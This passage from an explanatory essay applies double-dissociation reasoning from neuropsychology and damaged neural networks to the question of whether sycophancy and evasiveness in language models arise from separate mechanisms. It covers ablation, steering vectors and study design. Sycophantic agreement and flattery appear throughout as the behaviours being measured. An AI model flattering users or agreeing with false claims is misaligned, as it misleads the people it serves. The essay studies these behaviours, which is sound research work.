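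An equivalence test addresses this by requiring evidence that the cross-effect is small. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the largest cross-effect that would be too small to matter, such as 3 points. The researcher then claims there is no meaningful cross-effect only if the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and 3. Researchers conventionally use a 90 percent interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. In this example the interval would run from about −2.2 to 6.2, so the test would still fail.

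Passing can take a lot of data. If evasiveness is near 30 percent and the intervention has no effect on it, a researcher needs about 4,000 independent transcripts before the intervention and 4,000 after it for an 80 percent chance of passing with a 3-point margin. With 100 of each, the 90 percent interval would extend about 11 points on either side of the estimate, too wide to fit within the margin whatever the estimate was. Ashby and Bamber raise the same difficulty with state-trace plots, where it takes a large sample to distinguish a horizontal line from one with a slight slope.

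The margin also has to suit the behaviour's starting rate. A 3-point margin would allow a rise from 30 to 32.5 percent, which may be unimportant, but it would also allow a rise from 1 to 3.5 percent, which makes the behaviour more than three times as common. For rare behaviours, a limit on the ratio between the two rates is better, although it usually requires even more transcripts.

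## Double dissociations in damaged networks without separate parts

A double dissociation that passes these tests may rule out a single underlying quantity, but concluding that one part of the model produces sycophancy and another produces evasiveness is a further inference. Neuropsychologists cannot check this kind of inference directly, because nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a human brain. Researchers can check it more easily in small artificial networks, because they build the networks and know what parts they contain. Since the 1970s, they have trained such networks on simple tasks, damaged them and looked for double dissociations.

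### Training a small network and damaging it

Most of these networks have three layers of units. In a network that learns to read aloud, the input units hold a code for a word's spelling, the output units give a code for its pronunciation, and a hidden layer connects the two. Each unit multiplies the activity of every unit in the layer before it by a weight and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through the logistic function σ to get its own activity. The weights start random. During training, a program compares the network's output with the right answer and changes each weight slightly to reduce the error.

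All words share the same weights, so training on one word affects others. Bullinaria's 2005 chapter *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives an example from a partly trained reading network. Extra training on "dint" improved the network's pronunciation of "tint". Extra training on "pint", which has a different vowel sound, made it worse, and extra training on "comb" made little difference. The network therefore learns regular words, which follow the same pattern as many others, faster than irregular ones. It also learns common words faster than rare ones because it trains on them more often.

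Researchers simulate brain damage by removing some hidden units or connections, adding random noise to the weights, or shrinking all the weights by the same factor. Each damaged copy serves as one simulated patient. The words the network learned first tend to survive the most damage, because training has pushed their sums furthest from the point where the answer would change. Damage therefore usually produces a single dissociation, in which irregular words fail before regular ones, so a double dissociation needs further explanation.

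### Two opposite deficits in one reading network

The best-known example is based on two patients who had trouble reading after brain damage. CAV read 55 percent of abstract words but only 36 percent of concrete ones. He failed on "milk" and "tree" but could read "applause" and "evidence". PW had the reverse pattern, reading 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so the difference is not just that one had more severe damage.

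Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined a similar double dissociation in a network with no part reserved for either kind of word. Plaut and Shallice (1991) described an early version of this work in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*. Their network reads a word by way of its meaning. Its 32 letter units connect through 10 intermediate units to 98 units for features of meaning, such as being alive or having a duration. The second half of the network turns the meaning into a pronunciation.

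The meaning units also send signals to 10 "clean-up" units, which send signals back. This loop pulls an imperfect meaning towards the nearest one the network has learned. Networks that settle into learned patterns in this way are called attractor networks.

The network learned 40 words, in pairs that differ by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words an average of 18.2 features of meaning and abstract words an average of 4.7. The undamaged network read every word correctly.

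They then removed random connections, repeating each type and severity of damage 50 times. Damage to the direct path from letters to meaning mainly harmed performance on abstract words. Severe damage to the clean-up loop mainly harmed performance on concrete words, while milder damage to the loop affected both kinds about equally. Plaut and Shallice explain that concrete words get a lot of support from the clean-up loop because they have many features, which helps the network get them right when the direct path is damaged. Abstract words get less support from the loop and rely more on the direct path, so the network still gets many of them right when the loop is severely damaged.

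A simplified calculation shows how shared parts can produce a crossover. Imagine that concrete words get 40 percent of their support from the direct path and 60 percent from the loop, while abstract words get 80 percent from the direct path and 20 percent from the loop. Halving the strength of either part leaves this much support:

| | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path at half strength | 80% | 60% |
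| Clean-up loop at half strength | 70% | 90% |

Each damaged network does better than the other on one kind of word, even though both kinds of word use both parts. Sycophancy and evasiveness could dissociate in the same way if they drew on two shared processes in different proportions. That result would support the claim that the behaviours can be changed separately, but both behaviours would still use both processes.

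These explanations concern the average effect of damage in each place. Plaut also examined how much the effects varied between individual lesions of the same size, and concluded that this variation raises concerns about studies of single patients. According to *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024), random damage to either place in Plaut's network could cause either deficit. A psychologist who saw one patient with each deficit could therefore be wrong about both where the damage was and what the damaged part normally did.

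Bullinaria accepts the results but thinks the dispute over modularity is mostly about what "module" means. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's strict sense, a module is innate, hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere, and the clean-up loop is clearly not one. If a module is any component that can be damaged independently of others, the loop qualifies, but it is still not the module for concrete words that the double dissociation would have suggested.

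### One hundred simulated patients

Malharin and colleagues tested whether the same thing would happen in a simpler network, with no hidden layer and fewer opportunities for parts to specialise. Its 51 units for letters connected directly to 113 units for features of meaning. The meaning units also connected to one another, and these recurrent connections did the job of the clean-up loop. The network learned 60 concrete and 20 abstract words.

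They trained ten versions from different random starting weights and stopped when each version performed about equally well on both kinds of word. They then made ten copies of each version, which gave 100 simulated patients. In one experiment, they removed between 10 and 80 percent of the connections from letters to meaning. In another, they removed the same percentages of the recurrent connections. They measured error as the distance between the correct pattern of features and the pattern the network produced.

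Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually impaired performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some networks did worse on concrete words. Damage to the recurrent connections impaired performance on concrete words more in all the networks, apart from a few borderline cases at low levels of damage. Malharin and colleagues count the first result as a double dissociation produced by damage to a single place. They take the second as a sign that the recurrent connections had come to specialise in concrete words, giving even this simple network some division of labour.

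Their very lax criterion for a double dissociation requires only that one network make larger errors on abstract words and another on concrete words, however small the differences. With 100 networks, this will happen by chance in many systems. If the difference between the two errors followed a bell curve whose average was two standard deviations from zero, there would still be about a 90 percent chance that at least one network fell on the other side of zero.

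The criterion also compares the two kinds of word within each network, but not the two networks with each other. It therefore accepts the pattern Davies calls DD1, in which one network may be worse on both kinds. A stricter test would require each network to outperform the other on one kind of word by some minimum amount.

The lax criterion makes the result for the recurrent connections more convincing, because a network could easily have counted as having the opposite deficit, yet hardly any did. Some of the asymmetry might still come from how Malharin and colleagues measured errors. If damage silenced all the meaning units, the error would be the square root of the number of features the word should have. With the averages from Plaut and Shallice's word list, this would be about 4.3 for a concrete word and 2.2 for an abstract one, although the network would have lost both meanings completely.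 Measuring the share of words that the network still identifies correctly, for example, would avoid this problem.

### Selecting the most striking cases

Juola and Plunkett (1998) argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that some double dissociations are just the two ends of a bell curve. They trained a network to produce plural nouns and past-tense verbs. It had 130 input units, 200 hidden units and 160 output units, and the same connections handled regular and irregular words. Before any damage, the network was right on 99 percent of regular nouns, 97 percent of regular verbs, 90 percent of irregular verbs and 77 percent of irregular nouns.

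They then made 1,065 damaged copies of this network, each missing a random 3 percent of its connections. Some copies were barely impaired on regular verbs and others severely. Scores on irregular nouns varied similarly, but correlated only partly with scores on regular verbs. Some copies therefore did well on regular verbs and badly on irregular nouns, and others did the reverse. The same happened with most other pairs of word types, though Juola and Plunkett found few cases in which performance was badly impaired on regular verbs and intact on irregular verbs.

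They compare this to a neurologist's experience in an emergency ward, where most patients with head injuries have an unremarkable mixture of problems. Journals report the few with striking patterns, so readers see the extremes without knowing how many ordinary cases lie between them. CAV may be one of these extremes, since Plaut and Shallice describe him as the only known exception to the rule that patients with this type of reading disorder find concrete words easier.

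A set of 1,065 damaged networks contains more than 560,000 pairs, so extreme pairs are easy to find. If the difference between a network's two scores follows a bell curve, the most extreme networks in a set this large will typically lie more than three standard deviations above and below the average.

Some of the variation also comes from the small number of irregular nouns. There were only 26, and the undamaged network got 20 of them right. Juola and Plunkett expressed scores as a percentage of the undamaged network's performance, so one noun was worth five percentage points. If each damaged copy had an independent 70 percent chance of getting each of those 20 nouns right, the scores of 1,065 copies would range from about 35 percent to nearly 100 percent. Independent chance of this kind can't explain the variation in regular verbs, because there were more than 800 of them, so damage must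 often have affected many verbs at once.

The network was also unusually fragile. Juola and Plunkett stopped training as soon as it had seen all the words, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage at that point. Damage sometimes improved the scores for a type of word, presumably by removing something that had been causing errors. This contradicts the assumption behind performance/resource curves that having less of a resource never improves performance.

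Their remedy is to damage the same network repeatedly and report the average and the spread. This is impossible with patients but straightforward with a language model. A researcher who removes a random set of components and finds that only sycophancy falls can repeat the experiment with hundreds of other random sets of the same size. If the first result is extreme compared with the rest, it is weak evidence of how the model usually produces sycophancy.

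### Why the effect can disappear in larger networks

John Bullinaria and Nick Chater offered a different explanation, which is that many of these networks were too small. In Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, a network with 8 input units, 16 hidden units and 8 output units learned to copy a string of eight binary digits. The exception was that if the first four digits were all 0 or all 1, it had to flip the last three. This gave 224 strings that followed the main rule and 32 exceptions. The errors after different kinds of damage were:

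| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| All weights shrunk equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |

Removing a single connection could ruin performance on the exceptions, and removing a different one could ruin performance on the main rule. The network had about twice as many hidden units as it needed, but a few of them still mattered so much that each acted like a separate module. Shrinking all the weights together harmed performance only on the exceptions, so it never produced a double dissociation.

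They also found that the usual statistics could exaggerate dissociations. They gave the network random weights, with no training, and compared its errors on the two kinds of string 10,000 times. A chi-squared test should find a difference at the 1 percent level about 100 times by chance, but it found one 806 times. On a different task, such differences were rarer than expected. The test assumes that each string is independent, but a network processes similar strings in similar ways. Related prompts cause the same problem in tests of language models.

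Bullinaria describes a way to check whether a network is too small. The sum that reaches an output unit consists of contributions from the hidden units, each equal to a hidden unit's activity times the weight of its connection. Dividing one contribution by the whole sum gives

C = contribution of one hidden unit / sum of all contributions

This ratio can exceed 1 because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. For example, contributions of 7, −5 and 1 sum to 3, which gives an output of σ(3), or about 0.95. The first contribution has a ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. Removing it changes the sum to −4, which flips the output from a confident "yes" to a confident "no" of about 0.02.

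If 100 hidden units each contributed 0.03 instead, the sum would still be 3 but every ratio would be 0.01. Removing one unit would lower the output from 0.953 to 0.951. Bullinaria treats an output above 0.9 as a correct "yes", which corresponds to a sum of about 2.2, so the network would have to lose 27 units before it made an error.

Bullinaria calculated 10,000 of these ratios in each of two networks trained on the same task, one with 30 hidden units and one with 100. Many contributions in the smaller network were much larger than the sum they belonged to, but very few in the larger network were larger than the sum. Avoiding artefacts of small scale may take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

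In a network that passes this check, removing a random 20 percent of the connections reduces each sum by roughly 20 percent. This has about the same effect as shrinking all the weights by 20 percent, so the last row of the table is a better guide to large networks than the rows above it. Bullinaria and Chater had found that apparent double dissociations turned into single ones as they made networks more distributed, with regular items always surviving longer. They used this finding to challenge the claim, based on neural networks, that double dissociations are possible in fully distributed systems (Bullinaria and Chater, 1996).

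### A double dissociation that survives in a larger network

Bullinaria later found a double dissociation in a network with 100 hidden units. The earlier conclusion depended on regularity being the only important difference between the items, but frequency matters too. Marchman had reported in 1993 that damage to a network trained on past tenses harmed its performance on regular verbs more than on irregular ones. That seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater, but the irregular verbs had appeared up to 15 times as often in training. Bullinaria argues that this effect of frequency outweighed the effect of regularity.

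Bullinaria trained networks on 200 regular items and 20 irregular ones and varied how much more often the irregular items appeared than the regular ones. At low ratios, damage mainly harmed irregular items, and at high ratios it mainly harmed regular ones. At a ratio of about 30, removing a few units or connections mainly harmed regular items, while removing many mainly harmed irregular items.

A reversal like this is still only a resource artefact if all the damage is of one type, because the amount of damage then determines both scores. But Bullinaria removed hidden units in some copies and connections in others. Both types of damage lowered both scores, but at different rates, so plotting one score against the other gives a separate curve for each type. Choosing the right amount of each type made a full crossover possible, in which one damaged copy was better on regular items and the other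 was better on irregular ones.

The crossover shows that more than one quantity was involved. But the second quantity came from the experimenter's use of two kinds of damage, not from a part of the network that handled only regular or only irregular items. Two interventions on a language model could differ in the same way, for example if one changes a few activations and the other changes all the weights slightly.

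Bullinaria acknowledges that this result needs a careful balance between frequency and regularity. That balance may be common in language, though, because rare irregular words tend to disappear or become regular, leaving mostly common ones. Training data for language models could create a similar confound if, for instance, examples of flattery were frequent but inconsistent and examples of evasion were rarer but nearly identical. The two behaviours could then survive damage differently because of how the model had learned them.

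Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a reading network and found only a small interaction between word frequency and how consistently words followed the usual pronunciation. After they retrained the network to let it recover, the small differences became a strong dissociation. A researcher who retrains a damaged network therefore needs to measure it before and after retraining, because the retraining may explain the final pattern more than the damage does.

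### When real parts fail to show

A double dissociation can also point to the wrong parts in a system that does have separate parts. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) worked out the effects of 30 faults in a flip-flop, a simple electronic circuit that stores one bit. The circuit has seven logic gates and can do two tasks. In the repetition task, it copies each letter from a stream of "a"s and "b"s as it arrives. In the rehearsal task, it ignores new letters and keeps producing the last one it accepted.

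Five of the faults stopped repetition but not rehearsal, nine stopped rehearsal but not repetition, and 16 stopped both. A neuropsychologist who saw only these results might draw a diagram with one component for repetition, another for rehearsal and a switch between them. The real circuit has one stage that lets new letters in or keeps them out, and another that stores the current letter and produces the output. Both tasks use both stages, so the double dissociation wrongly suggests a separate component for each task and seems to rule out the shared stages.

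Chater and Ganis point out that a broken gate may do a different job, rather than just doing its usual job less well. An AND gate should produce a 1 only if both inputs are 1, but a damaged one might always produce a 1, always produce a 0 or copy one of its inputs. In the five cases with normal rehearsal, the circuit copied letters correctly until the first "b" and then produced "b" from then on. It had apparently lost the ability to change back to "a", which it needs constantly for repetition but not for holding a letter.

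The circuit does contain connections that matter for only one task, such as the feedback that keeps a stored letter in place. A double dissociation therefore still supports the weak inference that the tasks differ in some way in what they need, but it does not support the diagram with separate repetition and rehearsal components.

*Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) supports a similar conclusion. Medler and colleagues trained 20 networks on Bullinaria and Chater's task with eight binary digits, again with 16 hidden units each, and removed the hidden units one at a time. In the average network, removing any one of about five units harmed the exceptions more than the main rule, removing any one of about four harmed the main rule more, and removing any other unit affected both similarly or not at all.

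They also examined what each hidden unit responded to before the damage. In one network, ten units each represented a single digit of the input, and removing them harmed the main rule. Three units responded to the patterns that signalled an exception, and removing them harmed the exceptions. The last three had no clear role, and removing them made little difference. The network started with no specialised units but developed some during training. In this case, the double dissociation reflected the network's internal organisation fairly well.

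In a second task, removing units gave a less accurate picture of what each one did. A network with nine hidden units learned to judge logical arguments built around "if … then", "or" and "not both … and". Removing one unit caused 192 errors on "not both" arguments and none on the others. Removing another caused 96 errors on each of the two types of "if … then" argument and none on "not both". Medler and colleagues examined the second unit's activity and found that it also responded to "not both" arguments, although the errors suggested that the first unit handled those and the second handled "if … then". Other units could evidently judge "not both" arguments without the second unit's help.

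An ablation experiment shows what a network cannot do without a component, but the component may do more than that. If removing part of a language model reduces sycophancy and leaves evasiveness unchanged, that part may still contribute to evasiveness when it is present.

### Which lessons depend on the size of the network

These examples show that a double dissociation doesn't require separate parts, each dedicated to one task, but not that it can arise in a system with no specialisation. Plaut's network had two pathways that mattered to different degrees for the two kinds of word, and Medler and colleagues found specialised hidden units. Even in Bullinaria's larger network, the items differed in regularity and frequency. A double dissociation therefore indicates some relevant difference, but that difference may be in the items or the type of damage rather than in the network's parts.

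Artefacts caused by single units should become rarer in larger networks, but this depends on how many units a network has to spare for a particular task rather than on its total size. A language model with billions of weights could still depend on a few components for one behaviour. In the twelve models that Pandey examined, for example, a few attention heads carried the signal that a statement was wrong. The explanations based on shared pathways and on frequency do not require a small network. Selection of extreme cases should matter less in a more distributed network, where lesions of equal size should have more similar effects, but a researcher who tries enough lesions will still find the most unusual ones.

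In large networks, random damage can also lead to the opposite error of missing modules that exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 for everything else. Removing 10 random units would have about a 5 percent chance of damaging multiplication without touching any division units. Removing 50 would have about a one in five million chance. Failing to find a double dissociation with random damage is therefore very weak evidence against separate parts in a large network. An experimenter would need damage concentrated in the right place, as brain damage sometimes is when units that work together are close together.

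A double dissociation can still count against a specific theory if models built on that theory fail to reproduce it. After brain damage, the patient KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47 percent of irregular words. Another patient, WB, could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Bullinaria's reading networks, which use a single route from spelling to sound, can produce errors like KT's when damaged but not a pattern like WB's. Chater doubts that double dissociation is reliable as a general principle, but still considers WB's pattern a challenge for some network models of reading, even though it is only a single dissociation.

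## Weighing a double dissociation against rival explanations

A network with no separate part for each task can still produce a double dissociation, so researchers have to judge how strongly a given case is evidence of separate parts. Neuropsychologists have argued about this for decades and disagree even about what their field used to claim.

### What neuropsychologists claim for double dissociation

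Following Max Coltheart, Davies says that neuropsychologists use inference to the best explanation, which means listing the plausible explanations of some evidence and preferring the one that explains it best. Karalyn Patterson and David Plaut wrote in 2009 that double dissociation was always the "gold standard" of traditional cognitive neuropsychology, which they thought relied on dissociations to show unequivocally how the mind is organised. Davies argues that the field never relied on dissociations in this way. No scientific theory follows logically from the evidence for it, and neuropsychologists are unlikely to have thought that theirs were an exception.

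Davies borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between the likeliest explanation, which is the most probable given the evidence, and the "loveliest", which would provide the most understanding if it were true. When theories of the mind were diagrams of boxes and arrows, separate modules were often the only serious explanation of a double dissociation, because a diagram in which both tasks used all the same boxes did not show how brain damage could impair either task without the other. Davies thinks simulated networks contributed mainly by adding serious rival explanations.

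Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone objected in 2001 that the search for dissociations takes modularity for granted. If a patient has other problems, a researcher can dismiss the case as impure and look for a purer one. Each new pure case can then seem to justify another module. Goldberg, in *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, also calls theoretical inference from cases of strong dissociation circular.

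In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) rejects double dissociation as a general method for discovering cognitive structure. But in practice Chater's position is close to Davies's, since both want researchers to compare each result with specific alternatives.

### Rival explanations

The boldest explanation of a double dissociation is that the two tasks use completely separate systems. A more modest one is that the tasks share some components but each also has some of its own. Chater imagines an extreme case in which one person is allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but not prawns. Someone who knew no anatomy might conclude that people digest the two foods in separate systems, although they differ only in a few chemical details.

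Sycophancy and evasiveness could overlap just as much. A model might use the same mechanisms for both when it processes the question, retrieves the answer and detects the user's opinion, and use separate mechanisms only in a late step that selects the kind of reply.

Two tasks can also dissociate when both use every component but depend on them to different degrees, as concrete and abstract words did in Plaut's reading network. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, describes two modules that both help to recognise rectangles and ovals. The first processes rectangles more easily than ovals, and the second does the reverse, so mild damage to the first prevents recognition of ovals only, and mild damage to the second prevents recognition of rectangles only.

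More severe damage can help test this explanation. Destroying either of Glymour's modules would prevent recognition of both shapes, whereas destroying a module used only for ovals would not affect recognition of rectangles. With a language model, researchers can strengthen an ablation until the component contributes nothing. If sycophancy disappears and evasiveness still doesn't change, the model evidently doesn't need that component for evasiveness. If evasiveness does change, the result is harder to interpret, because removing a whole component may disrupt the model more generally.

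Chater also describes two tasks that use the same parts equally but have different backups. People normally stand up and use their right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write properly, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. Language models can also compensate for missing parts, so if a behaviour doesn't change when a part is removed, the model may just have another way to produce it.

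A double dissociation may appear even where there are no distinct components. Tim Shallice described two patients who were blind in different parts of the visual field. One could see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, and the other had the reverse. This is a double dissociation, but the cells that handle the two positions do the same job for neighbouring parts of a continuous space, so it makes little sense to call them separate modules.

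The choice of test questions could cause a similar problem. Suppose a sycophancy test uses mostly factual questions and an evasiveness test uses mostly personal ones. If one intervention changes how the model handles factual questions and another changes how it handles personal ones, the two scores would dissociate even when each intervention affects both behaviours equally on the type of question it targets. To check for this, researchers can measure both behaviours on factual questions, personal questions and questions that combine the two.

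### Which structures patients can reveal

Glymour asks which mental structures any method could distinguish using evidence of patients' abilities. Glymour represents a theory as a diagram of components and connections, and brain damage as the deletion of some of them. A patient can still do a task only if all the paths that healthy people need for it are intact. Glymour assumes that every possible combination of damage will eventually appear in some patient. A method succeeds if it settles on the right diagram after enough patients, even if the researcher never knows for certain that it has done so.

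Suppose people can take in a word by hearing or reading it and reproduce it by saying or writing it, which makes four tasks. In one diagram, all four tasks go through a central component. In another, each task has its own path. Both diagrams allow a double dissociation between saying words they have heard and writing down words they have read, because those two tasks use different inputs and different outputs.

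A patient who cannot say heard words but can do the other three tasks would be more informative. The connection from hearing to the central component must be intact, because the patient can write heard words. The connection from the central component to speech must also be intact, because the patient can read words aloud. If everything went through the central component, the patient would be able to say heard words too. The patient cannot, so the first diagram must be wrong. Glymour therefore thinks that researchers should ask which combinations of abilities occur, and that it matters less whether they form a single or a double dissociation.

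This argument fails if damage can be partial, as Shallice assumes. If repeating heard words demands the most from the central component, mild damage to that component could prevent only that task. The patient would then fit both diagrams. Glymour calls it "hopeless" to identify the structure under these assumptions unless researchers already know which tasks demand the most from each component.

Researchers can rarely find this out from patients, but they can investigate it in a language model by progressively damaging one component and recording when each behaviour changes. They first need to identify a suitable component. Some structures would also remain indistinguishable, since Glymour shows that even when damage is never partial, replacing one component with a well-connected group of smaller ones may not change which combinations of abilities can occur.

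### Whether neuropsychology's assumptions hold for language models

Davies lists three assumptions that neuropsychologists make when they infer the structure of a healthy mind from brain damage.

**Modularity** is the assumption that the mind consists of somewhat independent components. Whether language models are modular is an open question, and the answer may differ between behaviours. Coltheart points out that modules with separate functions need not be in separate places. If every module were spread across the whole brain, almost any injury would damage many of them, and studying patients "would get nowhere". Spread-out modules are less of an obstacle in language models, because a steering vector can target a pattern of activity across many neurons, though researchers have to find the right pattern first.

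**Subtractivity** is the assumption that damage can remove or impair components but not add any. A patient can learn a new way to do a task without violating this assumption, if the new method uses only components that were there before. In *Systemic neuropsychology*, Guiral (2026) emphasises that brain networks can reorganise after an injury and maintain a function by working together differently. The more a brain reorganises, the less we can infer from a patient's abilities about how it worked before the injury.

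Ablated models have an advantage here because their remaining weights do not change without further training. However, ablation can produce activations unlike any in training, and later layers may respond to these in unusual ways. Steering fits the assumption less well because it adds a signal to the model. Changes to training can also produce misleading double dissociations. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, produced opposite deficits with regular and irregular verbs by disrupting a single network's training in two different ways.

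**Universality** is the assumption that all healthy people have the same components, connected in the same way. Two copies of one language model satisfy this assumption exactly, but two different models may not. For example, Baez and colleagues trained probes on one kind of sycophancy, and these worked much better on another kind in Gemma than in Llama. If one intervention reduced only sycophancy in Gemma and another reduced only evasiveness in Llama, the results would not form a double dissociation within either model.

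Even systems with the same components can rely on them to different degrees. In one theory of reading, people can get from spelling to sound either directly or through a word's meaning. Some patients with damaged knowledge of meanings misread irregular words, while others read them normally. Plaut and colleagues suggest that the second group relied less on meaning before their brain damage. Coltheart calls this explanation circular, and Davies notes that there may be no independent evidence of how a patient read before the damage. With a language model, researchers can usually get that evidence by testing an undamaged copy.

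### Selective deficits among all patients

Alfonso Caramazza argued in 1986 that averaging patients' scores is justified only if their brain damage has affected them in the same relevant way, and that researchers cannot assume it has. He therefore favoured studying patients one at a time. But Juola and Plunkett pointed out that published single cases tend to be the most striking ones.

A case series examines many patients, each in as much detail as a single-case study would. Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021), in *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, studied 64 people at least nine months after a stroke affecting the back of the brain. They chose patients by the location of the damage, regardless of symptoms. They tested recognition of words, objects and faces with matched tasks, and compared each patient with 46 people who had not had a stroke.

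| Deficits | Patients |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Words only | 6 |
| Objects only | 0 |
| Faces only | 0 |
| Two of the three | 15 |
| All three | 22 |

The deficits clearly tended to occur together. If they had been independent but equally common overall, no more than about 10 patients would be expected to have all three and no more than about 7 to have none. The size of the damaged area probably explains part of this, since patients with more damage tended to do worse.

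However, 34 of the 43 patients with at least one deficit did significantly worse in one category than in another, relative to the comparison group. The "exception" in the title therefore refers to deficits confined to one category, not to dissociations in general. Requiring a significant difference between two scores is important because *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations* reports that the conventional criteria, which lack this requirement, often find false dissociations in people from the control group.

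The series of 64 patients includes some with opposite patterns. Five had a deficit only for words and did significantly worse with words than with either faces or objects. Another patient, with damage on both sides of the brain, had disproportionate trouble with faces and objects. If a paper reported only this patient and one of the five, the pair could look like strong evidence for separate systems, but among all 64 they look more like unusual cases in a population where the abilities usually decline together.

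Rice and colleagues think that word recognition may partly rely on processes not critical for recognising faces. They also warn that strokes in this area may miss a region important for faces, which could explain why nobody had a deficit for faces alone. Healthy adults read single words so consistently that even a slight slowing can count as a deficit, which may make selective word deficits easier to find.

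Gerlach, Barton and colleagues note in *Contrasting domain-general and domain-specific accounts in cognitive neuropsychology* that neuropsychologists have traditionally given such associations less weight than dissociations. But an association that recurs across many kinds of damage is harder to attribute to the two abilities happening to rely on nearby brain areas, and a theory of how the abilities work should be able to explain it.

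The equivalent for a language model would be to choose a large set of interventions before knowing their effects, then report how each one changed sycophancy and evasiveness. Caramazza's objection to averages would not apply to repeated tests of the same intervention, because researchers can damage every copy of the model in exactly the same way.

### Comparing how well the explanations predict the result

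Davies uses Bayes' theorem to show how a double dissociation can shift the balance between two theories. For separate and shared mechanisms,

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if separate) / P(result if shared)

where the odds are the probability of separate mechanisms divided by the probability of a shared one. A double dissociation supports separate mechanisms only if they make it more likely than a shared mechanism does. It therefore isn't enough to show that separate mechanisms could produce the result, or that a shared mechanism could.

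Simulations can help estimate these probabilities. Kim Plunkett and Stephan Bandelow damaged 13,720 copies of a network that used the same connections for regular and irregular verbs by removing a random 1 percent of the connections from each copy. By their strictest criterion, 126 copies had impaired irregular verbs and intact regular verbs, and only one had the reverse. Pairing that one copy with each of the 126 gives 126 double dissociations among about 94 million possible pairs, or 1.3 in a million. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single copy with the rarer pattern.

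A probability that low would make a double dissociation strong evidence against a shared mechanism only if the pair were chosen at random. Anyone who searched all 13,720 copies would have found one. The imbalance between 126 and 1 is also informative, because Plunkett and Bandelow expect separate routes to produce the two patterns at more similar rates. Researchers should therefore report how often each single dissociation occurs, as well as whether both do.

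The location of the damage can matter too. Coltheart has argued that facts about brain activity cannot confirm or refute a theory of how the mind processes information. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, challenges the related claim that behavioural data alone are enough. Davies shows how location can help with an imaginary brain that has only two places to damage. If there is a single mechanism, the probability of a double dissociation is 0.001 wherever the damage is. If there are two separate mechanisms, they are equally likely to be spread over the whole brain or to have one place each. If they are spread out, the probability is still 0.001. If they have one place each, it is 0.1 when the two patients have damage in different places and 0 when the damage is in the same place.

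If nobody knows where the damage is, the average probability of a double dissociation under separate mechanisms is 0.0255, 25.5 times its probability under a single mechanism. If the damage is known to be in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. Even with the higher ratio, someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 against separate mechanisms would still think them about half as likely as a single one.

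Knowing the location helps only if the mechanisms are in the same places in both patients. If the mechanisms were as likely to have swapped places as not, the ratio would stay at 25.5. This problem doesn't arise with copies of a language model, because each mechanism is in the same place in every copy.

Measurements of activity alone are weaker evidence than the effects of damage. Chater points out that two tasks can produce different hot spots in a brain scan even if they share almost all their machinery, or use all the same parts to different degrees. Probes on a language model's activations have a similar limit. Machery (2012) argues in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* that inferences from dissociations are better supported than the inferences from function to structure that are common in cognitive neuroscience.

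Before preferring separate mechanisms for sycophancy and evasiveness, a researcher should estimate how often the whole procedure would find a double dissociation if there were only one mechanism. One way is to apply the procedure to pairs of tests that should measure the same behaviour, such as two differently worded versions of a sycophancy test. The researcher can then apply it to pairs of behaviours that very likely have different mechanisms. If the procedure finds double dissociations in 10 percent of the first set and 60 percent of the second, finding one for sycophancy and evasiveness multiplies the odds of separate mechanisms by about six. If it finds them in 50 percent of the first set, the odds barely change.

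## Steering one behaviour and watching the other

Researchers can intervene on one behaviour of a language model and measure several others in the same experiment. Steering vectors are popular for this because they take little compute to produce and don't change the model's weights.

### Computing and applying a steering vector

A steering vector is usually a difference between two average activations. If h(x) is the activation for text x at a chosen layer and token, and n₊ texts show the behaviour while n₋ don't, the vector is

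w = (1/n₊) Σ h(x₊) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x₋)

If activations had only two numbers, and averaged (3, 1) for replies with praise and (1, 1) for replies without it, the difference w would be (2, 0). Steering replaces an activation h with h + αw, so with α = 0.5, (1.5, 4) becomes (2.5, 4).

The vector captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts. If the replies with praise are also longer, w will partly represent length, and adding it may make the model write longer replies as well as flatter more.

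### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues used this method to compare sycophantic agreement with praise and with genuine agreement, where the user is right. They classified answers as follows:

| | The answer is correct | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| The model disagrees | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

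Their texts cover simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual claims, such as which country a city is in. They varied whether the user's claim was correct independently of whether the reply contained praise. They did not try to separate deserved praise from flattery. They introduced the user as a professor, so calling the user brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18 was clearly excessive.

They kept only questions that the model could reliably answer. Under a neutral prompt, the correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as likely as the next most likely answer, and the model had to give it in at least 40 of 50 samples.

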